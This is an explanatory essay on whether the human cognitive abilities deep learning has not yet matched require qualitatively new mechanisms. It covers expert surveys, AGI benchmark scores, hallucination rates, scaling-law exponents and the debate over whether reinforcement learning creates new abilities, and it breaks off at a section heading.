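# Whether the hardest remaining human cognitive abilities require qualitatively new mechanisms in deep learning

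## The question and the background it needs

In deep learning, a large network of simple numerical units learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Since about 2012 it has displaced most other approaches to artificial intelligence (AI). Deep networks now beat people at chess and Go, solve olympiad mathematics, write software and hold conversations on almost any subject. People still do better at some things, such as learning a job over several months or cooking in a stranger's kitchen. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether networks can cover the whole range of human thought. They usually don't separate how hard the remaining abilities are to reach from whether a machine of today's kind can reach them at all.

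### Two claims

The difficulty claim is that the abilities deep learning has not matched are harder to reach than those it has, meaning that they require more of whatever is scarce, whether computing power, data, research effort or time. The mechanism claim is that reaching them requires a mechanism different in kind from current methods. Current methods are those behind today's chatbots, in which a transformer (a neural network design) is pretrained on large data, then trained by reinforcement learning (practice with rewards), and run with chains of thought (working written out before the answer), tools and notes.

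Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose a model's errors shrink by the same fraction each time its builders multiply the computing power by ten. The last improvement needed to reach human level might then take a thousand times as much computing power as the first, without requiring a new kind of mechanism. The difficulty claim would be true and the mechanism claim false.

For the reverse case there is a classic example. The simplest neural network is a single unit that multiplies each input by a number, its weight, adds up the products and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold. Give it two inputs, each 0 or 1, and ask for "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. With weights a and b and threshold t, the unit has to meet four conditions: 0 ≤ t, a > t, b > t, and a + b ≤ t. The middle two give a + b > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t, which contradicts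 the fourth. No amount of data or training gets round this, but a network in which two such units feed a third does the job easily. (Finding a good way to train layered networks took longer, but the missing part was tiny.)

Difficulty here has to mean difficulty for the research field, which is free to change its methods. If it meant difficulty for a fixed method, any ability beyond that method's reach would count as infinitely hard, and the claim that an ability requires a new mechanism would imply by definition that the ability is hard.

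Experts hold positions across the grid. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, sorts experts by when and how they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Its "scaling maximalist" is Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei predicted in January 2026 that models would perform at Nobel laureate level in several fields within one to two years, and has described a loop in which models good at coding and research produce the next generation. On the other side, the report places Gary Marcus, who doubts how far deep learning can go, and Yann LeCun, one of deep learning's pioneers, who thinks that models built to predict text lack any model of the world and cannot plan. LeCun has also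 long held that understanding the physical world is harder than language.

The paper *Position* (2026) fits a third cell. It accepts that scaling works but finds diminishing returns from enlarging any single model, and it proposes getting past this bottleneck with systems of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through series of actions. No prominent name is attached to the fourth cell, although Sarma and colleagues describe researchers who expect a few targeted innovations to bridge the gap in the 2030s or 2040s. All these placements take some judgement, because none of the people or papers discussed here addressed the two questions in these terms.

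| | Mechanism claim true | Mechanism claim false |
|---|---|---|
| **Difficulty claim true** | Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun | *Position*, if teams of agents count as current methods |
| **Difficulty claim false** | Unnamed researchers in Sarma and colleagues who expect targeted innovations to suffice | Dario Amodei |

### How current systems work

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that "cat" becomes "ubd" and "sun" becomes "ovt", then asks what "dog" becomes. The rule is to replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet and then reverse the word, which gives "hpe".

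The software first cuts the text into short pieces and turns each piece into a list of numbers. These lists pass through layers of units much like the single unit above, except that each unit outputs a graded number, f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the x's are its inputs, the w's its weights, b a constant and f a simple fixed function. A large model has many billions of weights. They start out random, and a fresh network can do nothing useful, as Rothschild (2026) points out in *The New Associationism*. Everything it can do later comes from adjusting the weights.

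Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. Its distinctive step is attention, in which each position in the text draws on earlier positions. The network computes a "query" for the current position and a "key" for each earlier one, and the better a key matches the query, the more information flows from that position. Attention can combine information from "dog", "cat" and "ubd" at the point where the puzzle's answer should come, even if a page of other text lies between them. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

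Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets most of the weights. The network reads a huge amount of text and at each point predicts the next piece. Its error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual next piece, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers this error. Rothschild classes this as supervised learning (learning from examples with the right answers attached) that needs no human to write the answers, because the text supplies them. After pretraining on text that includes the alphabet and many ciphers, a model may still answer "eph" because it skipped the reversal step.

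Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards addresses that sort of failure. The model writes many attempts at the puzzle, a program checks which ones end in "hpe", and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and the steps in the others less likely. Nobody has to write a worked solution, but the method needs an automatic check, which is possible for ciphers and code but not for eulogies.

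This training mostly improves the chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. Each pass through the network uses a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do. If the model writes out that d goes to e, o to p and g to h, and then reverses the result, it spreads the work over many passes, and each pass can use what the earlier ones produced.

All of this sits in the context window, the text and other input that a model can take into account at one time. The model may never have seen this exact cipher, but it picks up the rule from two examples with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. The model does not keep the rule after the conversation ends, which is why many critics ask for continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after training without losing earlier learning.

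The last component, the harness, is ordinary software that feeds the model its input, stores its notes and carries out its actions. It might let the model write a short program to try the rule on "cat" and "sun" before answering. The same weights can do much better in a good harness than in a poor one. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in one test set-up and what it can do in a better one.

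These parts can all improve separately. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd named four drivers of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing power used while answering (for instance, on longer chains of thought), and the software around agents. In October he judged that all four had kept working, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

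### Where the dispute came from

The critics of the 1980s wanted symbols, meaning explicit rules and structures like those of logic or grammar. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks treat learning as a sort of statistical modelling, and that such learning would never arrive at the systematic rules behind much of human thought. The philosopher Peter Carruthers still held in 2002 that networks had succeeded mostly at pattern recognition, and that there were principled reasons why they could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. Rothschild, who collects these passages, thinks the critics "backed the wrong horse". A model that works out the cipher from two examples is at least an awkward case for Carruthers. Arguments from principle about what networks cannot do have a poor record, so today's claim that new mechanisms are needed requires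 a stronger argument than these.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a general rule from that record in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then stalls, and general methods that can use more computing power, such as search and learning, overtake it. This happened in chess in 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov largely through massive search, and then in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Because computing gets cheaper every year, a method that can use more of it improves even if its design stays the same. The scaling hypothesis is the stronger claim that networks of roughly the present design will gain general abilities as they grow. Its supporters rely on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's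 prediction error to its size, data and computing power.

The essay is weaker evidence against the mechanism claim than the many people who cite it suppose. Sutton argues in it against hand-built knowledge, and a new general learning method would fit that argument as well as a bigger transformer would. Sutton is now among the critics himself. Rothschild quotes him as saying on a September 2025 podcast that supervised learning "is not something that happens in nature", and he wants agents that keep learning from their own experience throughout their lives. LeCun calls for world models, which are internal models that predict how the world will respond to an action. He told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that human-level AI will not come "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models), as Fortune (2025) reported.

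Rothschild argues that deep learning succeeded at image generation, language and game-playing only after someone saw how to recast each problem so that data could supply graded corrections, a step that explanations based on scale alone leave out. On this account, faster hardware and more data would have achieved little without it. The progress of the last fifteen years therefore came from new ideas as well as bigger machines, and both sides can cite it as evidence.

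### How opinion divides

The most quoted figure comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a learned society that surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). The survey drew 475 respondents. According to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

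That result is weaker evidence for the mechanism claim than it looks. About 20% of the respondents were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and only 19% worked in corporate research, where most of the largest models come from. Respondents also chose which themes to answer. A little over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and embodiment, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

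The wording is a bigger problem, because someone who expected larger pretraining runs to disappoint but reinforcement learning plus a good harness to succeed could honestly have ticked "unlikely". The report came out in March 2025, when models trained to reason at length were a few months old, and it is hard to know whether respondents counted them as a current approach. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel identified long-term planning, continual learning, structured memory of past episodes and causal reasoning as the missing abilities.

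Another question in the same survey is more directly about mechanism. AAAI asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require, and 61.8% of those who answered said at least half. This question is also ambiguous. A model that writes and runs a program to test its cipher is using a symbolic tool, but it is unclear whether respondents counted that.

More recent surveys mostly collect predicted dates, which are better evidence about difficulty than about mechanism. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel made in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, with AGI defined to cover only non-physical work. If that does happen, the median expert thought it as likely as not to happen by 2050. That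 is 24 years away, longer than the 14 years since deep networks took over image recognition, so the median expert seems to believe something like the difficulty claim, at least if difficulty is measured in years.

The same panel tends to underestimate the pace of progress, though. It also forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The expert median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR put an Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd found the same pattern over 18 months of forecasts. AI experts were more accurate than the general public and the best amateur forecasters, but they still expected slower progress than occurred.

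The experts also disagree a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same panel, attributed about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to differences between people and the rest to each person's own uncertainty. O'Donovan and colleagues, who surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in mid-2024, object to all forecasting surveys, arguing that these treat respondents as having privileged access to the future and hide how unsure scientists are. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but people can hold that view whether or not they think deep learning needs new mechanisms.

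Sarma and colleagues try to identify what the disagreement depends on. Language models drafted most of their text, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it, so this report uses it for how it sorts the arguments. Their "capability crux" is whether scaling existing deep learning architectures will be enough for AGI or whether the field needs fundamentally new approaches. It covers both whether scaling will keep producing gains and whether those gains add up to general intelligence.

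Those who answer yes to both point out that scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude and that nobody has given a principled reason for them to fail at any particular size. They add that the range of tasks large models can do suggests the models are learning something general. Those who answer no cite the limited supply of good human text, failures on problems unlike the training data, and missing capacities such as causal reasoning. But this second group includes both researchers who want one better training method and researchers who think the whole approach is mistaken, and only the latter clearly believe that qualitatively new mechanisms are needed.

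*From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the same two questions about the further step to superintelligence. It suggests that the first may matter more, which is a question of difficulty: whether the world can keep supplying money, chips and energy for long enough.

An especially strong version of the pessimistic view holds that current systems lack what general intelligence needs and also cannot invent it, so people will have to. If models can invent it, the claim that new mechanisms are needed could be true and still delay the field only briefly. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in November that some experts now think superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027, with AI already speeding up research.

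Sarma and colleagues would settle the crux by watching training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both camps expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so the scores alone would decide little. The more useful evidence would be whether the improvement carries over to unfamiliar problems, questions about cause and effect, and long tasks with many steps. A plateau in these areas would strengthen the case against scaling alone, but would leave open whether progress required a new mechanism or a better way of training the old one. Sarma and colleagues also concede that nobody yet has a reliable test to distinguish real generalisation from very good interpolation between things a model has already seen.

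## Which human abilities remain unmatched in late 2026

Any list of unmatched abilities depends on how one divides up the mind. Psychologists of intelligence have mostly used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well and attributes each group to one underlying ability. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory combines about a century of this work. It places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and short-term memory below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow this theory.

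### Ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to grade two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). The paper defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and tests for it in ten domains worth 10% each.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
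| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Retell a story two days later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
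| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech in a noisy room | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | React to a flash of colour | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain has several parts worth a few points each, and some parts have a numerical pass mark. For example, a system gets two points for transcribing clean speech with fewer than 5.83% of words wrong, the human level, and two more for getting fewer than 12.69% wrong on harder recordings. Many other parts have only a description and examples, so a person has to judge whether the system can do the task. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may reach different totals.

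*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten domains to a standard list of sixteen broad human abilities and notes that the domains omit six physical or sensory ones, including touch, smell and motor skill. A machine could therefore score 100% without being able to do physical tasks such as making a bed.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, counts the domains' origin in existing theory as a strength, because nobody can quietly drop the ones a system fails. It also points out that breadth across domains differs from the ability to cope with new conditions. Using the scores as evidence about mechanisms raises a further problem, because factor analysis groups skills by how they vary among people, and skills that go together in people may not go together in machines. A low score in a domain shows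 where a system is weak, but not that one missing part causes the weakness.

The zero for memory storage needs careful interpretation because the rules require the recall test to run in a new session with external tools switched off. A model with fixed weights retains nothing from earlier sessions, so it scores zero however capable it is. If a notes file counts as a tool, the rules also exclude part of what current methods include. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and searchable records as "capability contortions", compute-intensive workarounds that fail on jobs needing weeks of accumulated experience. They may be right, but a test that forbids these workarounds can't show how well they work. They suggest adding a small set of weights that keeps adjusting to experience, and the technique they cite for this dates from 2021.

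Hendrycks and colleagues have published total scores only up to GPT-5, and the total would be a poor guide to later progress anyway. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, the part that covers unstated rules, and they relate adaptation to the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. OpenAI's next-generation GPT-6 Astra has since all but solved those puzzles, but adaptation is worth only one point, so full marks would raise the total from 57% to 58%.

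A plain average also lets high scores hide failures. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recombined the ten scores with the generalised mean, Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ)/10)^(1/p). At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p falls the weakest domains count for more. Averaging the result over p from −1 to 1 lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (Fourati's figure for the total) to 24%. Giving weak domains more weight is sensible, but the result depends heavily on how zeros are handled. A single zero makes the mean zero whenever p is zero or negative, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth. That gives GPT-5 16% at p = 0, and a floor of a thousandth would have doubled it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile, which seems better.

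### Abilities that benchmarks rarely measure

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, think that the standard tests miss much of the gap. Training data mostly record what people wrote or did, and seldom the mental processes behind it. Someone who doubts a first answer, checks it and starts again usually publishes only the final version. Mineault and colleagues call the abilities that leave so little trace "cognitive dark matter", and name six:

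- metacognition, which is monitoring and correcting one's own thinking
- cognitive flexibility, or changing strategy when the rules change
- lifelong learning
- abductive reasoning, the leap from observations to a new explanation
- social and common-sense reasoning
- emotional intelligence

To see whether developers test for these abilities, they collected the 37 benchmarks in the launch documents of three leading models from late 2025. A language model then sorted the benchmarks by the most advanced ability each required, using three tiers: mastered by AI, partial progress, and rarely explored in AI research. Almost all the benchmarks fell in the middle tier. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2 (an earlier set of rule-finding puzzles) and a customer-support test. This count is partly circular, since we should expect few benchmarks for abilities defined as rarely explored.

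Mineault and colleagues' example of missing metacognition is more persuasive. They asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, ten times each, to build a web page for practising three chess endgames in which one move gives checkmate. The models wrote hundreds of lines of good code for the board and the draggable pieces, but none completed the task reliably, usually because the positions were illegal. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. A chess library the program had already loaded could have caught the error. They also gave Anthropic's coding agent repeated feedback, but it didn't change its approach. They expect that newer models may well manage this task.

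Mineault and colleagues look for the same weakness in long software tasks. If an agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute, it finishes a task of length t with probability e^(−λt), where λ is the rate of fatal mistakes. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is then ln(1/0.8)/ln 2, or about 0.32, times the length at which it succeeds half the time. This ratio is about 0.2 for models since GPT-4 and about 0.04 for people. A lower ratio means that success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer. Mineault and colleagues attribute people's lower ratio to their ability to notice mistakes and recover.

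The slow decline in human success as tasks get longer is weak evidence for a human advantage. The human curve is based on only two figures, 50% success on tasks of about 90 minutes and 20% on tasks of 16 hours. A mixture of skilled and unskilled people would produce the same decline even if none of them caught a mistake. Anthropic's Mythos model succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks. If both curves are extended, people would overtake it only on tasks of roughly 230 hours, which both would finish less than 2% of the time.

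Users report failures of the kind on the list. In November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, though he found that most other feedback was negative too.

Mineault and colleagues want to train ordinary transformers, with the usual learning methods, on better records of human thought: people thinking aloud, eye movements, brain recordings, and the hidden variables in psychologists' models of behaviour. They propose about 500 hours of recordings as a first test. If this works, the missing abilities are hard to reach because the data are scarce. That supports the claim that these abilities are hard for deep learning, but counts against the claim that they require new mechanisms.

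### The best results beside human scores

The table below draws on *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September launch announcement for that model, and on a report by the programmer Simon Willison about the model's recall of long texts. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests of models, published the document score in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) and the robot score in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A dash means the table has no directly comparable human score, so the verdict is a judgement.

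| Ability and test | Best machine result | Human baseline | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Scores near the ceiling | 65% for experts with PhDs | September 2026 | Matched |
| Advanced mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 98%, OpenAI | — | September 2026 | Matched |
| Unfamiliar puzzles (ARC-AGI-3) | 99.9%, OpenAI | — | September 2026 | Matched on this test |
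| Recall from texts of 512,000 to a million tokens (word pieces) | 96.3%, Willison | — | September 2026 | Matched |
| Transcribing speech | GPT-5 met both pass marks, Hendrycks and colleagues | 5.83% and 12.69% of words wrong | October 2025 | Matched |
| Using a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 72.6%, OpenAI | — | September 2026 | Close |
| Basic robot tasks (AA-Robotics) | 79, Artificial Analysis | — | November 2026 | Close, on basic tasks only |
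| Long professional documents (GDP.pdf) | 33.4%, Artificial Analysis | — | November 2026 | Far off full marks |
| Visual reasoning, such as mental rotation | GPT-5: 0 of 2 points, Hendrycks and colleagues | Pass mark of 80% on five tests | October 2025 | Far off in 2025 |
| Storing new memories without tools | GPT-5: 0 of 10 points, Hendrycks and colleagues | 10 of 10, by definition | October 2025 | Far off |

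Whether a model has reached human level depends on which humans it is compared with. On GPQA Diamond, experts with PhDs get 65%, while skilled people from other fields get 34% even with web access, so a model with 50% would have beaten the second group but not the first. This no longer matters for GPQA Diamond, because the top scores have run out of room to rise, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the test from its main index in September for that reason. The two oldest "far off" verdicts may also be out of date, since they are based on models more than a year old.

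Scores on the document test look worse than the ability behind them, because an answer passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. The test has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about a third of the tasks. Small differences in score also mean little. Gemini 4 Neon, a Google model, scored 33.4% at one effort setting and 28.0% at a higher one, a gap of about five tasks that chance could easily produce.

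### Knowing what one does not know

One part of metacognition does have a large public test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and lets a model decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined).

If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, answers 20 wrongly and declines 20, its rate is 20/40, or 50%. Correct answers don't enter the formula, so a low rate is impressive only in a model that also answers many questions correctly. A model that declined everything would score a perfect 0%. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

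The leading models of late 2026 differ widely in how often they guess at questions they can't answer. In November, Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. In October, around the release of *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it measured 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon had the best overall result on the test at the time, so it can't have got its low rate simply by refusing to answer. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest rate of these five models despite having the second-highest accuracy of any model.

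Training incentives would explain this well. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, guessing can't lower the score, so a model trained that way should always guess. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). The main AA-Omniscience index in effect sets c at 1, so a model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Artificial Analysis (2025) created the test partly because of this incentive problem, and found at its launch that all but three models were more likely to answer a hard question incorrectly than correctly.

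The rates can also change quickly. OpenAI cut its rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Google's fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported. (These older figures aren't strictly comparable with the late-2026 ones, because Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced and corrected many of the questions in October.)

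The spread between models in recognising their own ignorance is strong evidence against the claim that this ability requires a new mechanism. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, all these models are large transformers with broadly similar training. If the ability required something such systems lack, none of them should have it, yet Carbon does, while still answering many hard questions. A change in what training rewards is a simpler explanation, though Google could have secretly added an unusual component.

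The high rates are harder to interpret. A model with perfectly calibrated confidence could still guess whenever it had a 20% chance of being right, so 59% may reflect a low threshold for answering more than a lack of self-knowledge. There is also no human score to compare with. Hendrycks and colleagues set their pass mark at under 5% on a different set of factual questions, so we can't tell from Argon's 4% whether it would pass. And knowing that one has forgotten a date is a narrower skill than noticing, halfway through building a chess page, that the positions are illegal. AA-Omniscience can't test the broader skill because it consists of separate, self-contained questions.

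## What counts as a qualitatively new mechanism

The claim that deep learning needs a qualitatively new mechanism has no fixed meaning until somebody says which differences count as differences in kind. If Google got Gemini 4 Carbon to guess less by changing its training rewards, few people would call that a new mechanism. Yet reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards was also a change in training rewards, and it produced the models that reason at length before they answer. Someone who thought in 2022 that language models needed a new mechanism to reason can reasonably cite those models as proof, and someone who thought transformers were enough can reasonably reply that the models are still transformers.

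### Five criteria

There are at least five candidates:

- Computation: the system can compute something it could not compute before, as when a second layer lets simple units detect that exactly one of two inputs is 1.
- Learning rule: the system changes itself by a different procedure. Almost all of deep learning uses gradient descent, the gradual weight adjustment used in pretraining.
- Signal: the procedure stays the same but the feedback comes from somewhere else, such as a program that checks answers.
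- Storage: the system keeps what it learns in a different place, or learns at a different time, for instance in weights that go on changing after release.
- Scaling exponent: each increase in computing power removes a larger share of the remaining error.

The learning rule and the feedback signal are easy to confuse. Rothschild argues that one error-driven procedure underlies systems as different as chatbots and game-players, and that they differ mainly in how much work it takes to produce the feedback. Text already contains the right answers, whereas a game-playing program has to calculate its targets as part of learning. If Rothschild is right, hardly any modern AI system uses a new learning rule, but new signals are common. New signals are not trivial, though, because finding feedback precise enough to learn from is the hard part.

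### Exponents and constants

The scaling exponent needs numbers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models of two designs. One was the transformer. The other was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a leading design for text before 2017. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it reads a text one piece at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. If C is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, the prediction errors closely follow two curves:

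- transformer: error = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: error = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is a floor on the error, because no one can predict every next word in a text. Ten times the computing power removes 19% of the transformer's error above that floor and 14% of the LSTM's. At these rates, halving this error takes about 1,700 times the computing power for a transformer and about 31,000 times for an LSTM.

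By contrast, a training trick that lets a transformer reach every error level with half the computing power changes its curve to 1.9 + 86.2 × (2C)^(−0.093). The exponent stays the same, so the trick saves the same fraction at every scale, whereas a better exponent saves a larger fraction as scale increases. On the fitted curves, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the transformer's computing power. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5.

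Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a given quality of text prediction 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They tested the best-known refinements one by one and in combination, and at small scale these reduced the computing power needed by less than tenfold in total. The refinements also had little effect on the exponent, which was still 0.089 for a transformer without four of the post-2017 improvements. Extrapolating their curves to 2023 budgets of about 10^22 operations, the researchers could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributed 352-fold, a later correction to the balance between model size and data 3.7-fold, and everything else about 2.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the move to transformers supplied 72% of the gain.

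The exact figures are not very reliable. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude of compute. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, though the two large changes would still account for most of it. Researchers have also spent far less effort on learning how to scale LSTMs than transformers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has been greater at large scale, but suggests this may be because developers were scaling up and so looked for algorithms that worked well at that scale.

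If only a better scaling exponent counts as a new mechanism, language models got just one from the changes tested up to 2023, the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues think future progress may likewise depend on fundamentally new architectures, but one case is weak evidence for that, and their study leaves out reinforcement learning and long reasoning. The criterion is also questionable because the fitted curves for LSTMs and transformers level off at nearly the same loss, which implies that an LSTM could match any transformer given enormously more compute. A better exponent makes an ability practical to reach, so saying that an ability needs a new mechanism in this sense comes close to saying that it is difficult for current methods.

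### The criteria applied

The table applies all five criteria to four changes already part of current methods and to a fifth, updating weights during use, which they mostly lack.

| Change | Computes something new? | New learning rule? | New signal? | New place or time of storage? | Better exponent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks to transformers | No clear gain | No | No | Partly: earlier text stays available, not just a summary | Yes |
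| Chain of thought | Yes: more steps in sequence | No | No | Partly: working goes into the context window | Unknown |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Disputed | No | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Tool use and notes | Yes: other programs do part of the work | No | No | Yes: files outside the network | Unknown |
| Weight changes during use | Unclear | Usually no | Depends on the design | Yes: weights, after release | Unknown |

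The "no" for reinforcement learning's rule may look odd. Like pretraining, reinforcement learning uses gradient descent, but it trains on text the model wrote and multiplies each adjustment by the score for that attempt.

Every advance in the table meets at least one of the five criteria, and none meets more than two. If meeting any one criterion is enough, every advance in the table was a new mechanism, and the remaining abilities will very likely need another. Requiring all five would exclude even the transformer. People who disagree about whether the remaining abilities require new mechanisms may disagree mainly because they use different criteria.

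### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

The "disputed" cell matters most. If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model gained in pretraining, then pretraining limits what the model can do, and abilities that leave few traces in human text will need something else. If reinforcement learning can create new abilities, current methods have a way to go beyond their training data. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes the field as split on this question.

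Most of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, a base model, meaning one that has had only pretraining, might solve one puzzle in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. Reinforcement learning might then raise the first figure to 80% and drop the second to zero. Averaged over the two puzzles, pass@1 rises from 6% to 40%. But with 256 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve the first puzzle and has a 1 − 0.98^256 = 99.4% chance of solving the second, so its average pass@256 is 99.7%. The trained model's is 50%, because it can no longer solve the second puzzle, even though it is much more reliable on the first.

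Researchers don't know p exactly, so they draw n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. If two of ten attempts are correct, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only failures, so the estimated pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing in almost every comparison they made. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, and ran similar comparisons for code and visual puzzles. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. In one run, training raised the share of unseen competition problems solved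 in one attempt from 10.2% to 28.3%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts from 69.1% to 63.9%. On a 30-problem exam, one base model solved 23 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's working on 25 school problems it rarely got right, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning.

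The usual way of scoring attempts in reinforcement learning gives a reason to expect a ceiling on what models can learn from it. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, each attempt is scored by how far it exceeds its group's average. If every attempt fails, each one equals the average, so all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that a model picks up a new action only after that action has succeeded in enough groups of attempts. Researchers can calculate how many groups are needed before training starts.

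Another result from Yue and colleagues suggests where this ceiling comes from. A small model trained on a stronger model's written solutions had a pass@k well above the base model's at every k. The same network could therefore learn the missing solutions, but reinforcement learning had failed to find them. This is a problem with the training signal and gives no reason to think transformers can't do the reasoning.

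#### Longer training

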